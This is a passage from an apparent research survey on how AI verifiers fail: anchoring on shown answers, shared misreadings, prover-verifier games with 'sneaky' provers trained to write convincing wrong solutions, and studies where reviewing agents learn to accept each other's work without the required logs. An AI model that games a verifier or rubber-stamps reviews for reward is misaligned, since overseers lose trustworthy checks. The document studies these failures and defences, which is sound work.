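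Programming problems gave some evidence of this without any limit on reasoning. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote correct programs 30% of the time and, as verifier, accepted 45% of its wrong ones. Zhou sampled 16 programs for each problem and kept one that the verifier accepted, if there was one. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of chosen programs that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

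### Committing to an answer first

Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the trained solver's wrong answers even when told to solve the problem itself before judging and to reject the answer if unsure. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the solver's answer was still in view. The sample contained roughly 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% corresponds to accepting about one of them.

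Never showing the verifier the solver's answer worked about as well. On the full test set, the verifier accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B also improved when it had to commit to an answer first, with a false acceptance rate of 3.5%.

This rule comes with a limit of its own. Let c be the verifier's accuracy when it solves the problems without help. A wrong answer can pass only if the verifier independently arrives at the same wrong answer, so

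F ≤ 1 − c

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower because two models that both get a problem wrong often get different wrong answers. Strictly, c has to be the verifier's accuracy on the problems the solver got wrong, which may be lower than its overall accuracy.

The earlier rate of 0.719 is about ten times this ceiling, so the verifier cannot have been solving the problems independently and comparing answers, whatever its instructions. Zhou treats the excess as a measure of anchoring, but a verifier that never worked out an answer would exceed the ceiling too. Zhou capped the ordinary verifier's reply at 256 tokens, which had to include two scores and an explanation, so there was little room for working out an answer. Requiring a written answer both protects against anchoring and forces the verifier to do the calculation,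 and the experiment can't fully separate these two effects.

The rule also stayed reliable as a training reward. In three runs that rewarded the solver for matching the verifier's independent answer, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward kept the solver from becoming more convincing, but the training was short and did not clearly improve the solver's accuracy at arithmetic.

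The results with a second solver were less uniform. When Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. When Qwen3-4B acted as the verifier by solving the problems independently, there was no inflation in three runs, but one of these used a random seed that had produced no inflation under the original reward either.

Committing to a solution first can also make results worse if the verifier is too weak. On the programming problems, the verifier had to outline its own solution before judging. When the system picked from 16 programs, outlining first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 with an 8-billion-parameter verifier, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 with the 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

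### When the verifier shares the mistake

Suppose the verifier also reads "at most" as "less than". It commits to 1 on the list problem, accepts the solver's wrong answer of 1, and would reject the correct answer of 3. Solving first has kept the shown answer from influencing the verifier, but both models make the same mistake independently.

If the solver answers only 1 or 3 and the verifier reads the phrase correctly with probability c, the verifier's true acceptance rate is c and its false acceptance rate is 1 − c. The difference between these rates, J, is 2c − 1 and determines the strength of the learning signal. At c = 0.4, J is −0.2, and training pushes the solver towards the wrong answer. A verifier that is right on 93% of problems can still have a c near zero on every problem that contains "at most".

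Mistakes that vary do much less damage. Suppose the verifier is again right only 40% of the time, but its errors are spread evenly over ten different wrong answers. It then matches any particular wrong answer in only 6% of attempts, and J is 0.34. Solving the problem first therefore protects better against scattered arithmetic slips than against a shared misreading.

A verifier with a wrong answer of its own may do worse than one with no answer. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested older models as judges against human grading on finance, mathematics and reasoning questions. Judges given a deliberately wrong reference answer rejected many correct responses, and did worse than with no reference or one from an unrelated question. GPT-4o also chose between pairs of responses to questions it had answered wrongly. With its own answer as the reference, its agreement with human graders was only 0.14, where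 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A verifier may also form an expectation of the answer without being told to solve the problem. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without access to the source material flagged 20% of correct answers as faulty when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. According to the paper, the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer, which it then treated as correct.

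When a solver's answer to a generated problem disagrees with the reference solution, it is often best to recheck the problem and both solutions. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, gives each new problem to a solver that sees only the statement. If the two solutions disagree, the solver may have made an error, the wording may be ambiguous, or the reference may be wrong, so a joint review compares the statement, the attempt and the reference. Any change to the statement requires a new attempt.

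Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, use a stricter version to filter problems. One model alters a mathematics problem, and two others solve the new version without seeing the original or the first model's answer. The filter rejects the problem if either verifier gets a different answer, reports low confidence, or considers it badly posed. The verifiers can't anchor on a given answer while solving, but the filter also discards valid problems that are too hard for them. The list problem with the wrong key of 1 would still pass if both verifiers misread it.

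Judging shown answers can still be useful when the verifier is strong enough. Agrawal and colleagues took four attempts at each problem and, when the answers differed, showed them with their reasoning to a stronger model. They told the model that at most one answer could be correct and hid how often each had occurred. The model improved on a majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three tests without solving the problems again, whereas solvers lost accuracy when they judged their own attempts in the same way. The stronger model had helped select the altered problems in these tests, but it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the originals.

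This does not contradict the GSM8K results, because the verifier of Agrawal and colleagues compared ordinary attempts, while Zhou's verifiers judged answers from a solver trained to get its answers accepted. Seeing competing solutions may also help a verifier catch a shared misreading. A solution that states "5 is at most 5, so both 5s count" could alert a verifier that would otherwise have made the mistake.

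### Proofs have no single answer to compare

Matching answers works for numbers and short expressions, but two correct proofs of the same theorem may share no steps. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) therefore includes a warning that the reference solution may not be the only valid one. The verifier has to check the proof's own argument, so plausible-looking mistakes can again mislead it.

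*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its model grader gave some proofs credit because their sections and lemmas (intermediate results) resembled the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. In other cases, the grader mistook a false step that the whole proof depended on for a missing explanation.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models solved hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had solved correctly. This is somewhat encouraging, but it is a low bar, because a verifier that accepts every step is right about exactly the correct ones and so matches the solver's score.

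A reference solution helps, but it does not make a grader reliable on individual proofs. The grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a reference and marking guidelines, and its average grades for different models correlated closely with human experts' averages, at 0.93 on the harder problems. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked at its grades for 1,000 individual solutions and found that it gave 6 or 7 out of 7 to 31.7% of those that experts had scored 5 or lower.

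Showing the verifier other attempts at the same problem is the closest equivalent of having it solve the problem first. Dang and colleagues gave their grader three solutions from their own system's attempts. The share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 73.9% to 91.2%, but the share of incorrect solutions it accepted also rose, from 17.2% to 26.9%. Although the gap between the two rates widened, their full system produced better results with the stricter grader, which did not see the attempts. In that system, a wrong rejection only leads to another attempt, while a wrong acceptance can end the search with a bad proof.

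*RefGrader* (2025) points to another difficulty with partial marks. To judge how close an unfinished proof is to success, a model may have to complete the proof's own approach, not just solve the problem another way. The researchers improved the grading by supplying a set of reference solutions.

Dang and colleagues' system gives a verifier something to compare again. It takes an unproved claim from a promising proof and removes the surrounding argument. One fresh solver tries to prove the claim, and another tries to prove its opposite. The system records a result only if the grader gives full marks to exactly one of the two proofs.

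Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes up to n = 39, so a grader that reads the claim in a polished proof may accept it. A solver asked to disprove the claim needs only n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The system can then tell later solvers that the claim is false.

On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the full system scored 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without this step it scored 34.3%, even though Dang and colleagues allowed up to about 2.1 million tokens per problem, as much as the full system used on its hardest one. Some of the gain may come from proven lemmas helping the solver finish the proof, rather than from better checking. The system also still relies on a model to grade the proofs of the lemmas.

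### Training solutions to be easier to check

Another response is to train the solver to write solutions in which a weaker verifier can spot mistakes. The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. A good proof system is complete, meaning that the verifier accepts correct claims when the prover is honest, and sound, meaning that it rejects false claims whatever the prover does.

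Soundness requires more than a low false acceptance rate on a fixed set of answers. In Zhou's experiment, a change in the solver raised Qwen3-4B's false acceptance rate from 65% to 91%, even though the verifier stayed the same.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school arithmetic problems with known answers. One large model from the GPT-4 family acted as two provers, each with its own prompt. The "helpful" prover had to write correct solutions that convinced a verifier, and the "sneaky" prover had to write convincing wrong ones.

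Each round began with training a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Its examples came from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds, so it could learn from those provers' tricks. The provers then trained against this verifier. A solution that scored below the average for its batch received a reward of −1. For a solution that scored above average, the reward was its margin over the average, positive if the solution suited the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and negative otherwise.

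Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, even when the verifier's original training had used only a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, although Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the settings for every size.

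Another goal was for people to be able to check the solutions. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. When the solver was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder to catch, although that measurement came from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

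Kirchner and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes of such a game are exactly those with perfect completeness and soundness. Their proof assumes provers that can use any deterministic strategy, which real models cannot. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a related game, in which the prover sends a single message, loses this guarantee under less restrictive assumptions, so a stable outcome may be unreliable and a reliable proof system may not be stable.

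Hammond and Adam-Day propose letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds, which in principle allows it to check a much wider range of claims than it could from one message. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers have so far used prover-verifier games mainly for training. One exception is Self-Proving Models, a method in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the trained model about each answer. The method requires soundness against every possible prover, but measures how often the model convinces the verifier only as an average over a set of tasks.

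Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover in the OpenAI experiment was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a solver trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a clear justification.

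Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only to get correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes a solution that supports a wrong answer, and is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee train the translators and the verifier in alternating rounds, as in the earlier game.

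With Llama-2-7B as the solver, accuracy on school arithmetic was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the original game had an accuracy of 22.3%. They acknowledge that this comparison may overstate the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the prover in the original game could not reason before writing its proof.

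It is also unclear how much easier the translations are to check. Kim and Lee found them shorter and better structured, but did not test them on people. The translator must also present the 43% of answers that the solver gets wrong. For these answers, the reward formula penalizes explanations that the verifier finds more convincing than average, but it penalizes less convincing ones even more. Training therefore does little to make wrong answers look wrong.

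## How repeated feedback leads agents to accept each other's work unchecked

A plausible answer can persuade a verifier that reads it. When two agents review each other many times and remember that accepting was usually right, they can also learn to accept work they have barely seen.

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether repeated feedback leads agents to accept each other's work unchecked. Two agents running on the same model work through ten episodes. In each episode, each agent first uses tools to solve its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of the other's complete log of tool calls.

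In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain that the log never fits in the messages, which can carry about 1,000 characters per episode, while a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000. The rule therefore requires agents to reject every answer. After the verdicts, each agent earns 10 points if its verdict on the other's answer was correct, and 10 more if the other agent's verdict was correct too. It also learns which verdicts were wrong, writes itself a private note, and carries everything into the next episode.

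In 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once. On ten of the task sequences, the share of episodes in which they did so ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, but its share was still 82%. When Luo and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted work without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so by the sixth.

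### What accepting unseen work earns

Suppose the other agent's answer is correct with probability p. An agent that hasn't seen the log can expect

- 10p points for accepting, and
- 10(1 − p) points for rejecting.

Qwen3.6-27B solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Accepting earns more whenever the solve rate p is above one half, and the advantage grows as the agents get better at their tasks. This advantage doesn't depend on what the other agent does, so the two don't need to coordinate. If both accept, each earns an average of 17.4 points per episode, compared with 2.6 if both reject.

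The feedback accurately reflects whether the work was correct, but the rule depends on whether the agent had the evidence. An agent that follows the rule therefore learns in 87% of episodes that its verdict was wrong. After a few such results, one agent wrote to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. In Shi and colleagues' published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of cases after such a note and in 11.4% after other notes.

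The notes might only record a change that was already under way, but there is stronger evidence that the reward matters. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) ran 15 pairs of agents from each of three models for ten episodes without rewards or feedback, and no pair ever accepted each other's work.

Once agents accept each other's work by habit, their verdicts no longer help separate good work from bad. The percentages for untrained Qwen3.6-27B imply that it accepted 124 of 174 correct answers (71%) and 21 of 26 wrong ones (81%). With only 26 wrong answers, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the verdicts were informative. About 86% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 87% of all answers.

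### Why a fixed penalty fails

An obvious remedy is to make accepting wrong work more costly. Luo and colleagues analyse a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong rejection, with an extra penalty λ for a wrong acceptance. Without the log, the expected rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting still pays more if

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the penalty has to exceed about 11.4 for rejecting to be the better choice. At 0.95 it has to exceed 36, and at 0.99 it has to exceed 196. A penalty of 12 would therefore work for the current agents but stop working once they improved, because an agent that accepts everything would then rarely incur it. Setting a huge penalty from the start would let a few rare mistakes dominate the training signal.

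This calculation shows that a fixed penalty cannot enforce the rule, but an agent that accepts at p = 0.99 may be making a sensible choice if the penalty reflects the actual harm of a wrong acceptance. The rule is still useful because p is an average over past work, and an agent that accepts everything gives no warning when the quality of new work drops.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

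Luo and colleagues instead base the training reward on whether the log arrived.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of p. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection without evidence, so rejecting everything doesn't earn the highest reward when logs can arrive. A program checks whether the log arrived by searching the messages for an exact copy of it.

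The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. During play, the agents still saw the original points and feedback, and only the training signal changed. Each private note received the same reward as the verdict that followed it, and the agents received a separate reward for correct answers on their own tasks.

On ten new task sequences, mutual acceptance fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In a comparison a third of the way through training, leaving out the separate task reward lowered the share of tasks solved from 86.7% to 80.8% and raised mutual acceptance from 8.3% to 25.0%.

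The trained agents received more discouraging feedback than the untrained ones because they kept rejecting work. After such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. They acted on such a note in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%.

Training one agent does not improve its partner's reviewing. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted work without consulting the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, but the untrained agent still did so in 69.0%. Mutual unchecked acceptance became rare in these pairs only because it requires both agents to skip the log. The untrained agent, which did half of the reviewing, skipped it as often as before.

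### Intervening after the habit has formed

Most developers would first try changing the conditions the agents work under, which is cheaper than retraining them. Cahyono tested several changes on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, using only the code-checking tasks and a shorter exchange of messages. For each model, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at their second mutual acceptance and resumed each one under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of the following episodes, usually four or five per pair, in which both agents accepted without the log.

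| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped, agents informed | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both memories cleared, reward continued | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Both memories cleared, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

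Stopping the reward did little to reduce unchecked acceptance in two of the three models, so the habit can continue after the incentive is gone. The unexplained penalty also did little, although it applied to every acceptance without the log, including correct ones. With p at 0.87, accepting would earn −1.3 points on average under this penalty, while rejecting would still earn 1.3. But when the other agent's work is correct, both verdicts earn 0. Four episodes may have been too few for the agents to notice that rejecting now earned more. Naming the violation in an audit message worked much better for GPT-6-Luna, but not for the other two models.

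Replacing one agent resembles staff rotation, which *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists among the measures that keep human overseers from growing too close to those they oversee. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted without the log, so mutual acceptance ended, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. With the reward running, the newcomer rejected at first but often learned to accept too. Using a different model as the newcomer did not prevent this, and such pairs reached two more mutual acceptances within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

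Clearing both agents' memory completely stopped them from accepting each other's work unchecked only when the reward had also ended. While the reward continued, fresh DeepSeek pairs soon accepted each other's work as often as pairs with one experienced agent. Clearing only part of the memory was even less reliable. Deleting the old messages ended mutual acceptance for GPT-6-Luna, but left it at 45% for Gemini and 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the private notes left it at 66% or more for all three models, so the notes may matter more for starting the habit than for keeping it.

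Making the evidence available was the most reliable change. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and gave one agent in each pair faulty work. Over three episodes per pair, the other agent accepted that work in 0 of 45 cases each for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek, and in 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with cleared memories accepted none. The experienced agents began rejecting faulty work in the first episode, without any penalty or audit.

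### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Researchers call this behaviour collusion, but they define it differently. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes a definition that requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a shared benefit at someone else's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems and notes that intent may be hard to establish in simple systems.

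Mutual acceptance fits the broader definition better. Cahyono found an explicit agreement to accept in 5 of 15 Gemini histories, 4 of 15 DeepSeek histories and none of the GPT-6-Luna histories. The agents also showed little secrecy. In a small extra test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the log had arrived, and an honest "no" took 10 points from their partner. All 60 answers from agents with the habit were honest, although the same agents had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work they were asked about. They also accepted only 2 of 27 wrong pieces of work when the partner admitted that the work might be wrong and asked for a favour.

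An agent could obey the rule by rejecting everything, and the instructions were to maximize reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". But a reviewer that always rejects is useless, and a human team in that position would probably ask for a better rule. Cahyono calls accepting summaries a reasonable adaptation at first, and says the problem is agents that keep doing so after the reward has stopped.

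"Mutual approval" describes most of these cases more accurately than "collusion", and the choice of word affects what a developer looks for. Searching the messages for a secret deal would turn up nothing in the GPT-6-Luna runs, but counting the acceptances that have no log would reveal the habit. It harms whoever relies on the approvals. Most of the accepted work is correct, but the review did not improve it.

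### When the evidence can be sent

Agents learn to accept each other's work unchecked only if they receive feedback about outcomes and retain it, for example through memory or training. Many of the admission filters described earlier don't meet these conditions. In *Agentic Proposing*, for example, the verifiers see the proposer's whole session and judge each problem separately. The risk is greater for long-running agents that review each other's work and remember how earlier reviews turned out.

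Agents in such a system can usually send each other the evidence, and Cahyono's last experiment suggests that this solves the problem. However, a script delivered the logs, so the experiment didn't test whether agents would send or request them. The reported rates also cover only faulty work, so an agent that rejected everything would have passed.

Luo and colleagues let agents send the logs themselves. The log was counted as reaching the untrained reviewer in only half of the cases. When it wasn't, the agents still accepted in 95 of 100 verdicts. Some of those logs had arrived complete but in a slightly different format. When only letters and digits are compared, the log was missing or incomplete for 74 of 200 verdicts, and the agents accepted in 70 of them.

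Training helped less here than it did when the log couldn't be sent. By the looser comparison, the trained agents still accepted in 42 of the 56 cases without a complete log. In 18 of those 42, at least 90% of the log had arrived, and a reviewer with no copy of its own can't easily tell that something is missing. The other 24 had larger gaps. The drop from 65.0% to 1.0% therefore shows that training can teach agents to reject when evidence is impossible to get, but we can infer less from it about whether they will insist on evidence that is inconvenient to get.

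The evidence also has to be enough to show whether the work is correct. Luo and colleagues suggest applying their method to rules such as approving code only after the tests pass. But faulty code can pass its tests, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that when the training reward is based on tests, a reviewing model is rewarded for calling that code correct.

Even good evidence takes effort to read. Under the original points, an agent that checks properly earns 10 for its verdict, while one that accepts blindly earns 10p on average, where p is the probability that the work is correct. Checking therefore adds 10(1 − p) points, which is 1.3 at p = 0.87 and only 0.1 at p = 0.99. If the effort of reading a log outweighs that gain, the agent does better by skipping it.

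*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) studies the same difficulty, the "verifier's dilemma", in blockchains, where independent parties check each other's computations for payment. If nobody cheats, checking takes effort and finds nothing, so a verifier does best by approving everything. If cheating is rare enough, the expected payment from any bounded reward for catching it is less than the cost of checking.

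Language models check reliable partners less. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put six models in a survival game in which checking a teammate's answer cost a coin and relying on a wrong one could be fatal. With a teammate that was always right, four of the models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks than they did without memory of earlier games. Checking less was often sensible, and the model that kept checking most, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored worst because it rarely committed to an answer. The models also responded to failure. Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 checks per game after the teammate had three good games and two bad ones, compared with 1.3 when the teammate never failed. These were small experiments with simple arithmetic puzzles, but they suggest that agents may cut back on checking even when no rule prevents them from doing it.

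Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other would not restore the incentive to check. According to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), which studies students who grade each other's work, such schemes always allow stable outcomes in which the reports are uninformative, for example when all reviewers agree because they approve everything.

Several blockchain schemes plant deliberate errors instead, and the same could work for agents. If a developer added enough faulty work to make a fifth of all items wrong, checking would be worth 2 points per item, however good the agents' own work became. This works only if reviewers can't recognize the planted items without checking them, and the developer has to run many reviews of work that nobody needs.

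## Whether a different model checks better than the same model

Planted errors give a reviewer a reason to check, but a diligent reviewer can still miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Developers often respond by having a different model do the checking. The case for this rests on three premises:

- A second check helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.
- A model tends to repeat its own errors.
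- Different models make different errors.

Simple arithmetic supports the first premise. The other two are claims about how real models behave, and the evidence for them is mixed.

### What a second verifier adds

In the earlier example, a verifier with a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 20% checked 1,000 drafts, 400 of them valid. It accepted 360 valid problems and 120 invalid ones. Suppose the developer now passes these 480 problems to another verifier and keeps only those it also accepts.

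| Second verifier | Valid problems kept | Invalid problems kept | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 120 | 75% |
| Same rates, independent errors | 324 | 24 | 93% |
| Same rates, overlapping errors | 324 | 72 | 82% |
| Identical to the first | 360 | 120 | 75% |

If the second verifier's errors are independent of the first's, it accepts 20% of the 120 invalid problems that the first accepted, or 24. If the two verifiers share blind spots, the second may accept 60% of them, or 72, even though its false acceptance rate over all 600 invalid drafts is still 20%. An identical verifier accepts all 120. Running the same model twice can remove random errors, but not a misreading that the model repeats on every run.

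The calculation is simplest in terms of odds. Before the second check, the odds that an admitted problem is valid are 3 to 1. Afterwards they are

new odds = old odds × (share of valid problems accepted / share of invalid problems accepted)

where both shares refer to the problems that passed the first check. With independent errors, the multiplier is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. With overlapping errors, it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

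The second verifier's usefulness therefore depends on how often it accepts the mistakes that got past the first. It may accept many of them because its errors overlap with the first verifier's, or because it is lenient. A verifier with completely independent errors that accepts 70% of all invalid problems would let through 84 of the 120, more than the verifier with overlapping errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Making their errors less correlated does not necessarily reduce the number of errors they share.

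### Whether models repeat their own mistakes

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model makes every time. They asked Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each. They called an error consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A method that looks for disagreement among a model's own samples detected consistent errors about as well as guessing.

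In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Hiding the wrong answer and asking the model the question again did not help much. The model gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time, and only about 8% of the new answers were correct.

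Solving the problem before judging an answer does not help a verifier on every kind of problem. It cut the false acceptance rate to about 1% on school arithmetic, but on the five medical datasets, comparing the answer with a fresh solution by the same model raised the rate from 68–76% to 83–95%.

General leniency does not fully explain why the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing who had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgements. Even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's mistakes were to verifiers in general, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had produced the wrong answer itself. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' comparable mistakes would accept about 70% to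 90% of its own.

The models also favoured their own correct answers, so self-checking does less harm in practice than these ratios suggest. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, models were on average about 18 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, and about 10 points more likely to accept a correct one. The difference between the true and false acceptance rates, J, was therefore about 7 points lower when a model checked its own work, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 12 points. Much of that came from one model, Gemma-4-E4B, whose J was 26 points lower. The other five averaged about 3 points lower, and two of them had a slightly higher J when checking their own answers.

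### Whether different models make different mistakes

In the most encouraging result, from Tan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong. But this figure doesn't count questions on which Llama gave that wrong answer in half of its attempts, and it doesn't measure how often Llama would accept the wrong answer if shown it.

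Newer models also seem to differ. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But a low overlap does not prove that the errors are independent. If the figure is the number of shared errors divided by the number that either model made, two independent verifiers that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. Some of the difference also comes from strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in the coding tasks as requirements. A strict verifier mostly errs by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, and those errors can never coincide. Their overlap can therefore be low even if the lenient verifier catches no bad work that the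 strict one misses.

However, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and because a mistake in the answer key would cause models that chose the correct answer to be marked wrong together.

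The 60% and the 9.6% are compatible because they measure different things. Two models can often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong and still catch most of each other's errors. For example, if the second model is wrong on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 18% of the first model's mistakes.

Coming from the same company made surprisingly little difference to how often models agreed on errors. On the larger leaderboard, it raised agreement by about 7 points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company added only 2 points, whereas agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing models from different companies also does not guarantee that the models are different. One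 Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement connecting them.

Comparing models of different accuracy requires some care, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A standard correction is

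error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If these two models are both right on 85% of questions and both wrong on 5%, the observed agreement is 90% and the error consistency is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where zero means independence. The second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

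*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the models' confidence. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, switching developers now adds less independence than it did with weaker models. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how far the pattern holds for today's models writing long solutions.

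Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version. The analysis can't show that similarity caused the higher scores.

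Even a different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialized judging models from two vendors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialized models, and passing work from one judge to the next brought only small gains. Shared training data could explain this, but so could unwritten conventions that the human graders followed and the judges had no access to. If the conventions are the cause, adding more judges would not help, even if they came from different sources.

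### Self-checks, family checks and outside checks compared

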